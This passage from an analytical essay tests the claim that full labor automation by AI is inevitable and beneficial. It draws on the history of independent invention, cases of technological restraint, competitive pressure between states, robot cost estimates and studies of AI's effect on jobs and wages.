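The value of delaying full automation depends on what it leads to. One participant suspected that the founders see it as an ordinary technology that upsets a society built on jobs. If people stay in control throughout, they can correct early mistakes later, so the timing matters less. If full automation leads to AI far more capable than people, some early mistakes may be permanent, and developers who start later may know more about how to avoid them.

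Zvi shares this concern about the data Mechanize sells for automating jobs. He calls it "dual use" because it could make models both more useful at work and more intelligent in general. If superintelligence is near, he thinks the company would have to choose its tasks very carefully for the benefit to outweigh the danger. He also doubts the founders' assurance that people could live on their investments, since property rights have never been secure over the long term and would be even less secure for people whom AI had overtaken.

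Advocates of a pause want to stop AI development, not just slow it. The essay *the future will be weirder than that*, addressed to animal-welfare campaigners, argues that the correct choice is to stop building AI until people know how to make it safe. It argues that only two futures are plausible. Either progress slows, through natural limits or a deliberate decision, or superintelligent AI transforms the world beyond recognition.

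A ten-year pause would need only the power to delay that the founders already concede, but a pause until AI is safe has no end date. If nobody ever learned how to make AI safe, that pause would mean giving the technology up, so its advocates also have to deny step 2. They also have to show that a later arrival would be gentler, because delay could make the change more sudden. A similar fear lay behind Altman's argument for starting early.

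### Who accepts which step

Barnett and colleagues accept all five steps in the table. Their opponents all reject step 6, that people should hasten full automation, but differ widely on the earlier steps.

| View | 1. Inventions come in a set order, soon after they become possible | 2. Nobody can forgo a technology with overwhelming advantages | 3. AI that replaces workers wins | 4. Full automation will come | 5. Its benefits far exceed its costs |
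|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology can be steered (Drago) | Accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones, denies a set order | Denies | Doubts | Denies that it is certain | Denies |
| Collective agency can grow | Does not dispute | Denies for a better-coordinated future | Leaves open | Denies that it is certain | Doubts |
| Ownership is undecided | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, barring a catastrophe | Only if people share ownership |
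| Chance diverts history | Accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones, denies that societies converge | Denies | Leaves open | Denies that it is certain | Leaves open |
| Timing and preparation matter | Can accept | Can accept | Can accept | Can accept | Depends on when and how it comes |
| Pause until AI is safe | Can accept | Denies, if the pause may never end | Accepts | Denies that it is certain | Only if AI is safe |

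## What the history of technology shows about inevitability and restraint

The first two steps of the founders' argument are claims about the past, so we can test them against the historical record. Step 1 is that someone makes an invention soon after it becomes possible. Step 2 is that societies cannot forgo a technology that gives its adopters quick, overwhelming advantages.

For step 1, the founders point to inventions that several people made independently, and to similarities between societies that had no contact. The writer Kevin Kelly had already used both arguments in *Progression of the Inevitable*. He also cited long-run trends such as Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which he thought nobody had managed to change. Kelly admitted that inevitability could not be indisputably proved without a time machine.

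### Inventions made more than once

Barnett and colleagues give three examples of near-simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to make aluminum by running an electric current through aluminum oxide dissolved in the molten mineral cryolite. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany built the first jet engines within about a year of each other in the late 1930s. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth.

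Sociologists use the term "multiple" for an invention or discovery that several people make independently. In their 1922 paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 multiples, and by 1961 Robert Merton had found 261. A multiple is good evidence that the invention didn't depend on any one person. If Alexander Graham Bell had fallen ill before he patented the telephone in 1876, people would probably still have had one at about the same time.

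Merton went much further. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made. The founders quote a neighboring sentence, in which he says that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. But Merton's proposal was a hypothesis, and no single discovery could refute it, because its defenders can always suppose that rivals were close behind and stopped when they heard the news.

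Merton was also more cautious about inevitability than the founders are. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians know who made a discovery, but they usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody could say how many capable people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If funders reduced that number too far, he warned, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Merton was defending research grants that looked wasteful because they paid several teams to do the same thing. By his reasoning, a government might also be able to hold a technology back by reducing the number of people working on it.

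A list of multiples doesn't show how common they are, either. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects studies that tried to measure this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. Structural biologists deposit nearly every protein structure they work out in one database, where 2.9 percent have more than one independent discoverer. The rate for patents is far lower, at about 0.02 percent. Until 2013 the US patent office had to decide who came first when two applicants claimed the same invention, and it made 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period.

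A discovery's inevitability depends on how long the world would have waited for it if the first discoverer had given up. If someone else has a 3 percent chance of making the discovery in any given year, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years is about 54 percent (0.97^20). With a 10 percent chance each year, it falls to 12 percent. Clancy thinks that most papers and patents resemble the first case, and that important ones are closer to the second because important problems attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular cluster of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster.

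Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, studied about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He searched the history of each for other people working on the same invention. In 105 cases (55 percent), someone else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. In 72 of those cases (38 percent of the full list), someone else had succeeded or come close. For example, more than 30 people in England and Scotland tried to build a mechanical reaper before Cyrus McCormick first ran his in 1831.

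These figures depend on some difficult judgments. Julius Lilienfeld patented the idea of a transistor in 1926, when nobody could have made suitable materials for one, and Potter counted it as a multiple. Potter wasn't sure whether Gray's telephone was a serious attempt or just a description. He left out Thomas Hancock's method of hardening rubber because Hancock apparently worked it out from a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

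The legal scholar Mark Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writing that almost all significant technologies were invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time, and that many of the exceptions came from accidents. Potter found no rival for 85 of his 190 inventions, even on his loosest definition. His count therefore doesn't support "almost all", but it does support the founders' weaker point that several people are often close to making an important invention.

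### What the counts leave out

All these counts start from inventions that somebody made. If an invention was possible in 1850 and nobody thought of it, it isn't on Wikipedia's timeline or in the patent records.

Many possible inventions could go unmade even if several people often make the same one independently. Suppose that each invention possible in some period has 0.9 independent inventors on average, and that chance alone decides which inventions get them. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random events of this kind, about 41 percent of possible inventions (e^(−0.9)) have no inventor, about 37 percent have exactly one, and about 23 percent have two or more. A historian can see only the inventions that had an inventor, and 38 percent of those had more than one, which matches the share of multiple successes Potter found.

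His result is therefore compatible with people having missed two-fifths of the inventions within their reach, but it doesn't show that they did. Real inventions differ greatly in difficulty and appeal, and people may make in the next period what they missed in this one. Inventors also tend to stop when a rival succeeds, which hides some multiples. Records of technology may omit more multiples than those of science. A researcher who identified 10,927 pairs of simultaneous scientific discoveries explains in INSEAD Knowledge that scientists can share credit for a discovery, while the rules for inventions are less flexible.

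Periods of isolation offer a better test, because people who can't read each other's work can't copy it or drop their own projects when they hear of it. During the First World War, according to research that Clancy describes, the share of citations going to scientists on the enemy side fell by 85 percent, and the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike with every year of fighting. During the much longer Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields in which Americans did little work. One problem had stumped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis for 20 years, and he had asked everyone in America who might have known the answer. After the Cold War ended, a Soviet colleague helped him with it.

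But the arrival of Soviet results didn't clearly transform American mathematics. The number of papers and the number of citations to them hardly changed. Perhaps the most important ideas had already reached the United States, or mathematicians in both countries had found them independently.

Clancy takes a middle position in the essay *Are Technologies Inevitable?* He thinks technology is strongly path-dependent, meaning that where it starts greatly affects where it ends up. People have tried only some of the enormous number of ways to combine existing parts, and a design that gets ahead early, often by luck, attracts more money and talent and pulls further ahead. But useful combinations may be rare, and inventors can look ahead for them. If history ran again, Clancy would expect the major kinds of technology to appear sooner or later, but he thinks policy can greatly affect their timing,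 order and details.

This is good support for the claim that full automation will happen at some point, but it counts against the founders' stronger claim that the same technologies will come in roughly the same order and way.

### The wheel in Mesoamerica

The founders' other evidence for step 1 is that isolated societies converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilization that had developed apart from his own for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish nevertheless shared, including irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero, a hereditary nobility and a professional army. They compare these similarities to those between octopus and human eyes, which evolved separately but have much the same parts.

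A list of similarities is weak evidence if someone chose the items after seeing which ones matched. The Aztecs had no iron, alphabet or carts. The order of inventions also differed, since the Maya were using a zero by the fourth century CE at the latest, without iron tools, while people in western Asia worked iron for many centuries before anyone there used a zero. Drago makes a similar objection about evolution, pointing out that spiders have eight eyes and that many very different animals survive.

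The founders include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilizations made independently, and Drago uses it as his main counterexample. Archaeologists have found small clay animals in Mexico that roll on wheels and axles. Many come from the Gulf Coast, and in 1987 Richard Diehl and Margaret Mandeville described others from the Toltec city of Tula. Most are centuries older than the Aztec empire, and it is unclear whether they were toys or ritual objects. Nobody has found a cart from before the Spanish conquest. The founders are right that people in the Americas invented the wheel independently, but as far as anyone can tell, nobody there used it to carry goods for at least 500 years.

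The usual explanation is that Mesoamericans had no horses or oxen to pull carts. Drago rejects it because people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows themselves. He notes that the Maya built a raised, almost perfectly straight road more than 60 miles long, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals.

The history of the wheelbarrow makes the Mesoamerican case look less strange. Europeans had wheeled vehicles by about 3500 BCE, but wheelbarrows became common in Europe only around 1200 CE, long after the Chinese had adopted them. If people who used wheels every day went without such a simple and useful device for more than four thousand years, Mesoamericans could easily have overlooked it without ever deciding against it. They could also move goods without wheels, using professional porters overland and canoes to supply the Aztec capital, which stood in a lake. The historian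 Richard Bulliet has shown that in much of the Middle East, people who already had carts largely gave them up for pack camels for more than a thousand years.

The founders could reply that the wheel gave no overwhelming advantage to people without strong animals. That reply would defend step 2 but not step 1, which is about inventions in general.

Most of Drago's other examples also involve delay. Greek craftsmen built a geared device for predicting the positions of the sun and moon in the second century BCE, and by his account nobody made anything as complex again until the fourteenth century CE. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. These cases show that a technology can be possible for longer than most civilizations last before anyone makes it, but not that any technology stays uninvented forever.

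### Cases of restraint

Restraint can prevent a technology, delay it, or reduce its use. Since the founders concede that governments can delay and regulate technologies, only a case of lasting prevention would contradict step 2. But for someone who wants more time to prepare for full automation, a long delay would be a success.

| Technology | Restraint | How long | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
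| Silk-making | China kept its methods secret | Many centuries | Korea and Japan learned the methods early, Byzantium only around 550 CE | Delayed elsewhere |
| Industrial machinery | Britain banned exports of many machines | About 1774 to 1843 | Smugglers and emigrants took the designs to Europe and the United States | Delayed elsewhere, probably not by much |
| Nuclear weapons | Treaties, pressure and protection by allies | Since the 1960s | Nine states have them, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads to about 12,000 | Used less |
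| Nuclear power | Strict regulation and public opposition in the United States | Since the 1970s | It supplies nearly a fifth of American electricity, but utilities have built few new reactors | Used less |
| Biological weapons | An international ban | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge program, but no state openly keeps such weapons | Used less |
| Strong encryption | US export controls and a plan for government access | Mainly the 1990s | The software spread worldwide | Hardly delayed |
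| Human cloning | National bans and scientists' own norms | Since the late 1990s | Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person | Prevented so far |

China made full use of silk, and Britain of machinery, and each wanted only to keep others from doing the same. Their cases therefore show that a country can sometimes keep a profitable secret for a very long time, though this was far easier when news traveled slowly. Neither case shows what happens when a society tries to do without a technology.

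The same is true of the founders' example of the printing press. Catholic rulers licensed and censored printers, and Barnett and colleagues count this as a failure because Protestantism grew anyway. But these rulers wanted to control what people printed, and they had presses of their own. In Spain and Italy they largely kept Protestantism out. The Ottoman Empire is a better test. Ottoman Turks had no press printing in their own language until the 1720s, almost three centuries after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about how far the sultans prohibited printing and how far readers and scribes preferred manuscripts.

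In the 1990s, American officials tried to keep strong encryption from most people and quickly failed. The founders overstate what happened when they write that the government prosecuted developers. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for three years and dropped the case without charging him. The example still supports step 2, since anyone could copy the software for free and send it abroad in seconds. Large AI models are harder to reproduce because training them takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, but a trained model's files are as easy to copy as any others.

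Nuclear weapons are the founders' main example, and they support step 2 better as a claim about humanity than as a claim about individual countries. Humanity as a whole did not forgo them, but most countries have, including some that could build them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and more than sixty years later the number is nine. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart. Germany and Japan never built any, and both became rich. The founders can fit these two countries into their theory, because American protection was a kind of substitute. Even so, they weaken the claim that any nation refusing AI will fall far behind, because they show that a country can sometimes do without a decisive technology if an ally has it.

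Biological weapons fit the theory more easily. The United States gave them up in 1969, when it already had nuclear weapons and its military saw little use for them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them and then violated it on a vast scale. The treaty had no inspections that could have caught this.

The founders accept the remaining case, human cloning, as an apparent counterexample, but say that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. It may have been feasible for much less time than that, which would weaken the counterexample further. Scientists announced the first cloned sheep in 1997, but Chinese researchers reported cloning monkeys by the same method only in 2018.

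Their first point is less secure, because "centuries" looks like an exaggeration. One participant in the forum discussion of the essay argued that cloning could supply the equivalent of millions of great mathematicians, which would probably be an immense advantage. If a country had started in 2000, its clones would now be in their mid-twenties and starting research careers. Genes alone may not reproduce a great mathematician, and few governments would wait 25 years to find out, but that is still a delay of decades rather than centuries.

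In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, listed other technologies that people have held back although someone stood to gain a great deal from them. Her group has since collected more. The examples include geoengineering, genetic changes to human embryos and many kinds of medical research. Another is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Grace writes that American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

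The strep A case shows that a technology can be very valuable without giving anyone an advantage over a rival. A country with the vaccine would have had healthier children, but it would not have been able to conquer its neighbors or ruin their economies, so other governments felt little pressure to develop it first. Step 2 is about competitive advantage, while the founders want automation mostly to improve welfare, above all through cures. The history of restraint suggests that welfare benefits are much easier to hold back than competitive ones.

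### How competition selects technologies

In his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that military and economic competition can force societies down a narrow path even if nobody wants to take it. He calls this military-economic adaptationism.

Technology spreads through a process much like natural selection. Societies differ in their tools and in how they organize their use. Those whose combination of the two produces more wealth or military power grow faster, win more wars and attract imitators. The others have to copy them, accept a weaker position or risk being conquered. Over time the powerful combinations spread, even to people who disliked them.

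A small difference in growth rates, if it lasts, can leave a country that refuses a technology much weaker than one that adopts it. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth from 2 to 5 percent a year. After 50 years, the adopter's economy is 11.5 times its original size and the other's is 2.7 times. If both spend the same share of their income on their armies, the adopter now spends more than four times as much. The country that refused may still be richer than before, and might be content with that if it didn't have to defend itself against other countries.

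The pressure is strongest when rivals threaten each other's survival, when the advantage is large and comes quickly, and when others can see and copy it. It is much weaker when one power faces no serious rival, when an ally provides protection, or when competitors make an agreement and can check that everyone is keeping it. Dafoe also thinks scale matters. Someone looking at one laboratory over five years will mostly see people making choices, but over centuries and across the whole world, selection has much more time to cancel out the choices that made a society weaker.

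Japan's restraint with firearms lasted as long as peace and isolation made it low-risk. Japanese armies used huge numbers of guns during the civil wars of the sixteenth century. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country and closed it to most foreigners, guns lost much of their importance for more than two hundred years, though they never disappeared. Historians dispute how deliberate this was. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

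Competition between societies favors whatever makes a society powerful, which may or may not make its people better off. An autocracy with a large army can spread at the expense of happier neighbors. So if competition makes full automation inevitable, that inevitability is not evidence that automation will be good.

### Could anything refute the claim?

Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research effectively stops, which is a broader claim than step 2. It is about capabilities, so it doesn't require people to invent any particular machine. It also sets no date and doesn't depend on rivalry.

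The conjecture applies only if research continues, which matters for AI. A catastrophe that ended research would not contradict it, but a permanent ban on one technology while other research continued would. Bostrom recognized this in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where he gave two ways the conjecture could be false, although no finite number of years could prove it false. Some capability might be possible in principle but too difficult for people ever to reach, or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so.

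Even if the conjecture is true, full automation doesn't quite follow, because it requires machines that do every job as cheaply as people do. A society could build a few expensive laboratory models with the capability and never make it cheap. Costs often fall because people use a technology on a large scale, as with solar power, and whether they do is partly a political choice.

Drago's charge that step 2 is unfalsifiable is partly fair. The founders don't define an overwhelming advantage or say how long "quick" is, so they can classify each case after they know how it turned out. But they give a reason why cloning's benefits would come slowly, and anyone can examine that reason without knowing whether people have been cloned, so their treatment of cloning isn't simply circular. They also can't explain away every case this way. If several rival states had been able to build nuclear weapons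 in 1945 and none had done so for a century, the founders could hardly say that the bomb offered no military advantage.

The lack of a deadline is a bigger problem than the vagueness about advantages, and a probability for each year would solve it. Suppose the founders said that, once a decisive technology becomes feasible, there is at least a 10 percent chance each year that someone builds it. The chance of going 30 years without it would then be at most about 4 percent (0.9 to the power of 30), so a 30-year gap would be strong evidence against them. If they said at least 1 percent a year, the chance could be as high as 74 percent, and the same gap would be weak evidence. Without a figure, the claim is of little use to anyone deciding what to do in the next 30 years.

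A fair test would have to set its criteria before anyone knew the outcome. Independent experts would identify technologies that were feasible, had no good substitute, and would give their owners a large advantage within, say, ten years. Researchers would then count how many remained unbuilt after several decades, although rivals could afford them. Even a few would be strong evidence against step 2. Nobody has done this for past technologies, and it would be hard to do well because technologies that people considered and dropped leave far fewer records than those they built.

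The founders' claim about AI is easier to test than their claim about history. Barnett and colleagues predict that a country that refuses AI will soon trail well behind the others. That prediction would be false if a country kept AI from replacing its workers for 20 years while its neighbors allowed it, and the country's income and security held up.

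## Whether AI that replaces workers must win over AI that assists them

A country that kept AI from replacing its workers could still let AI help them. It would fall far behind its neighbors only if that help were worth much less than replacement. In step 3 of their argument, the founders claim that it is worth much less, and they support this with a single example, about cleaning rooms.

### What it costs to clean a room

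Barnett and colleagues compare two ways an employer could improve cleaning. The first is to give a cleaner better tools, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm that helps pick up trash. The cleaner would work faster but would still have to spend part of the day in every room, so the supply of cleaners would limit the number of clean rooms. The second is to buy humanoid robots that clean rooms without a person present. A factory could build a thousand of them, and they could clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues think the same logic applies to virtually every job.

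The example leaves out prices. Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and takes an hour to clean a room. A tool that costs $1 a room makes the cleaner three times as fast, so each room now costs $7.67, made up of $6.67 for 20 minutes of labor and $1 for the tool. A hotel has a financial reason to choose the robot only if it does the same job for less than that. Without the tool, the robot would have needed to beat only $20, so a good assistive tool makes replacement harder. It doesn't save every job, though, because a hotel with a fixed number of rooms now needs a third as many hours of cleaning.

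The threshold also falls if wages fall. At $10 an hour, the cleaner with the tool costs $4.33 a room. Cleaners can therefore keep their work by accepting lower pay, up to a point. If robots clean a room for $5, a cleaner with the tool can earn at most $12 an hour and still compete. That maximum falls to $3 an hour if the robot price is $2 a room, and to zero at $1, which is the price of the tool alone.

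This is why it matters that factories can mass-produce robots. While robots are scarce, their owners can send them wherever they earn most, which may leave people plenty of cleaning work. Once anyone can order another thousand, competition pushes the price toward the cost of building and running one more. That cost could fall below what a person needs to live on. So the founders' mechanism works if robots become both numerous and cheap, and can work without people.

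### The part that stays human

Many machines fall between the founders' two options. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes companies that pay workers in low-wage countries to remotely oversee small fleets of partly autonomous delivery vehicles and step in when one gets stuck.

If people must still do even a small part of a job, that part limits how much machines can speed up the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If people must do 5 hours of a 100-hour project, the project still takes 5 hours even when machines do the rest instantly, so it can go at most 20 times faster. If machines do their part only ten times as fast as people, the project takes 14.5 hours, which is about seven times faster than before.

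A bottleneck like this makes the remaining human work essential, but it doesn't necessarily keep many people employed. Suppose machines instantly do the work that used to take people 95 of every 100 hours, and the price falls enough that customers buy twice as much. People then work 10 hours for every 100 they worked before. Customers would have to buy 20 times as much to keep everyone as busy as they were.

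The founders could add that developers have more reason to automate a task once it becomes the bottleneck. If people do all of a 100-hour project, automating the last 5 hours saves 5 percent of the labor. Once machines do the other 95 hours for almost nothing, those 5 hours are nearly the entire cost, and a developer who automates them can take most of the market. This is a good argument if the last part is merely unprofitable to automate today. It is weaker if people still do that part because it is exceptionally difficult, because the law requires a responsible person, or because customers want one.

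### What robots can do and what they cost

Whether a machine can do a task, whether it costs less than a person and whether people actually use it are separate questions. A robot may clean a hotel room well in a demonstration but still cost more than a cleaner. Even if it later becomes cheaper, hotels may keep their cleaners because guests dislike the robot or regulators have not approved it.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), published on September 30, estimates robots' ability to do physical work in the United States and the cost of using them. The researchers assessed about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations, weighting them by the time they take and the number of people who do them. They used the company's own model, Claude, for some of the judgments about what robots can do, according to Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*. They also graded each task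 by how much the surroundings would have to be adapted. The lowest grade is for tasks that no present robot can do. The next three, in ascending order, are for tasks that a robot can do only in a place built for it, such as an assembly line, in a fairly orderly place, such as a warehouse, and in a place as unpredictable as a public street.

Anthropic found that robots can do about three quarters of physical work, or 34 percent of all working hours. They can do most of this only in limited settings, which explains why being able to do a task is so different from replacing the worker who does it. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports that robots need purpose-built surroundings for 49.8 percent of physical tasks and can't do 26.3 percent at all, which leaves about 24 percent that they can do in a warehouse or on a street.

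Anthropic estimates that robots are currently cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. One of these tasks is packing goods by hand, where a robot costs $45,400 a year and a worker costs $49,000. El Español reports that automating the work of welders, cleaners and dishwashers costs between 3.8 and almost 6 times as much as hiring people.

Some tasks can make it more expensive to replace a worker than to employ one. According to the Korean reporter 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, robots can do 97 percent of a packer's work. A robot with a camera can also weld, but a welder moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the quality of the work. Automating all of this would take several more machines, for a total of about five times the cost of a person.

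Cleaning, the founders' example, is currently a poor business for robots. Dagens PS notes that cleaning robots are often slower than people and can do only some of the steps. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company, will bring a humanoid robot to a customer's home for $60 an hour. Its rival Asimov sends a human cleaner covered in sensors, with the first three hours free and later visits starting at $10 an hour. Neither price is a good guide to costs, because both companies want the data from the visits to train robots.

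Anthropic calculates that if robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3 percent a year, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Prices would fall by about 70 percent over that period. If they fell by 10 percent a year instead, they would drop that far in less than 12 years, and at 20 percent a year in under six. Hindustan Times reports that the average price of humanoid robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell by 72 percent between 2023 and 2025.

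That doesn't mean the 40 years have already passed. An employer who buys a humanoid must also pay for installation, supervision and repairs. More than 60 percent of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, so most weren't competing with workers. 최 reports that a further 20 percent fall in price would raise the cost-competitive share only to 0.8 percent.

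Anthropic finds that each year robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously could not do. If that rate continued for 40 years, robots would still be unable to do about 12 percent of physical work.

Both trends count against full automation within the next few decades, but the founders expect AI to break them. Alex Gajewski of Pantograph, one of the robot makers in the Hindustan Times report, predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. If he is right, the price of a robot would soon no longer include the wages of the people who build it. However, he has a company to promote, and a robot that assembles another from finished parts still depends on whoever makes the parts.

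### What has happened to jobs so far

Office work doesn't need a robot, so a business can start using an AI agent as soon as it is good enough. Even there, people use AI for far less than it can do. In a March 2026 study, Anthropic estimated that AI could in theory handle 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs. People were using Claude for about 33 percent, according to NDTV's *Worried About AI Taking Your Job?*. The researchers attributed the gap to legal restrictions, technical limits and the need for human supervision.

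People who use AI mostly use it for help, according to a study of 2 million conversations with Claude described in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Coding agents can work with much less supervision, but Anthropic says that users of its agent Claude Code still spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Records like these probably overstate how common assistance is, because a company that has fully automated a job no longer has a worker there to start a conversation.

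Employment figures don't have this problem. Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, followed 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025 and compared those in which people use Claude heavily with those in which they use it less. They used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the less exposed group after 2023 from the change in the more exposed group. If wage growth slowed by 3 points in exposed occupations and by 1 point elsewhere, for example, the method would attribute 2 points of the slowdown to AI.

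Edlich and Slok found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in the exposed occupations declined by 6.7 percent, and by 24.3 percent among service workers. They think employers are taking the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. If so, workers, like the cleaners who accept $12 an hour, are already lowering the price that a replacement has to beat.

The method works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without AI, which is unlikely for these years. American employers raised low wages unusually fast during the staff shortage after the pandemic, and then the shortage eased. Since the largest declines are among the lowest earners, some of the apparent effect of AI may come from the end of that boom.

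Anthropic's researchers also found "limited evidence that AI has affected employment to date", CBS News reports, and only suggestive evidence that employers were hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. Slower hiring could be an early sign of replacement, because a company can leave a junior position empty without dismissing anyone.

By contrast, *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026), a RAND dissertation, found that employment grew faster between 2005 and 2023 in occupations more exposed to AI. The pattern held for people who collect and interpret information but reversed for people whose work is to influence or assist others. Nearly all of this period came before AI agents. The dissertation also includes interviews about medical coders, who translate patients' records into billing codes. AI now does the simple cases that beginners used to learn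 from, so hospitals may need more experts while training fewer.

Forecasts based on exposure have been wrong before. Anthropic cites a well-known estimate that a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to moving abroad. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

All of these results are consistent with both the founders' expectation that AI will assist people before replacing them and the view that assistance will last. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to check whether employers still keep people in jobs that AI can already do completely and cheaply.

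### The case for building assistants

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the Stanford economist Unger and the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan argue that AI that assists workers looks like a stage on the way to AI that replaces them partly because so few researchers work on improving assistance. They accept some automation, but they think attempts to automate all human labor are technically and economically unpromising and that AI researchers put too much effort into them. They blame both economic incentives and the culture of computer science for this.

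Unger and Narayanan propose building "white-box agents", which show the user their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps. Today's agents mostly deliver a finished result. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings may produce another in the same style, but it can't take a painter through the stages of making one, because it wasn't trained on them. Programming is an exception, since programmers record their changes as they work. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents could only produce finished programs that no engineer could read. They think these agents would replace engineers instead of making them more capable, and that most other professions are now in this position.

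Slow responses are another obstacle to AI that assists workers. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, people would stop talking things through with them and just hand over tasks. Unger and Narayanan want agents that are thorough, fast enough to work alongside someone, and open to redirection at any point. They report that many programmers who now supervise coding agents feel overloaded and no longer get absorbed in their work as they used to.

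Unger and Narayanan recognize that the data the program needs to build better assistants could also be used to train AI that replaces the workers being assisted. White-box agents need step-by-step records of how lawyers, doctors and scientists work, and companies are already collecting such records to automate those jobs.

Two lines of economic research support the idea that too much effort goes into replacement. In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson warned against making imitation of people the main goal of AI. Workers lose bargaining power when a machine can imitate them, but may gain it when a machine lets them do new things. He also thought imitation was too modest a goal. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had endless leisure and all the clay pots they wanted, but no vaccines or airplanes.

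Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, has studied what determines the direction of innovation. Companies do research where they expect profit, and each advance makes further advances in the same direction easier, so an early lead can last. Profitable innovations don't always benefit society. If a robot cleans a hotel room for $7.60, the hotel saves 7 cents per room by replacing the cleaner, who loses $6.67 in pay. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies" because they displace workers while barely raising productivity.

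Taxes can make the problem worse. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at more than 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent. If the cleaner with the tool costs $7.50 a room before tax and a robot costs $8, adding 25 percent to the cost of labor and 5 percent to the cost of machines raises the cleaner's cost to $9.38 and the robot's to $8.40. The hotel will choose the robot even though it costs more before tax.

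A government could correct this, and as long as the two technologies cost about the same, the correction could determine which one companies buy and improve. If robots cleaned rooms for $2, the correction would make little difference.

Drago expects customers to push for AI that assists workers. He argues that a harmful technology creates a "countermarket" for its remedy, as fast food has done for weight-loss drugs. People whose jobs are at risk will pay for tools that keep them competitive. They far outnumber the companies buying automation, and their needs are more varied. Individuals also try new products faster than large companies do. Drago therefore thinks the makers of these tools could learn faster and cut their costs sooner.

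In the cleaning example, this would mean a better tool. If robots clean a room for $5, a cleaner who earns $20 an hour and works three times as fast with a tool that costs $1 a room is more expensive. A tool that made the cleaner six times as fast for the same $1 would lower the cost to $4.33 a room, making the cleaner cheaper again. But people's desire to keep their jobs can only fund attempts to develop such a tool, and can't guarantee that anyone will work out how to make it.

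### Whether assistance is only a stage

The founders would reply that the cleaner's victory is temporary, and chess offers some support. After the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people working with computers could still beat computers alone. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an open tournament against a field that included grandmasters with computer help. But this period lasted less than a generation, and by the late 2010s chess programs were so strong that a human partner added little or nothing.

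Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it easy to train a machine to play. Most jobs are less clearly defined, and people have knowledge of their customers and workplaces that nobody has written down. Drago thinks a personal AI model that learns from this knowledge could do better at some tasks than a general one. That would help its owner compete, but a model that has learned what its owner knows may soon be able to do the work alone. The owner could still earn money from the model, so it matters who controls the models, but this doesn't suggest that people will keep working.

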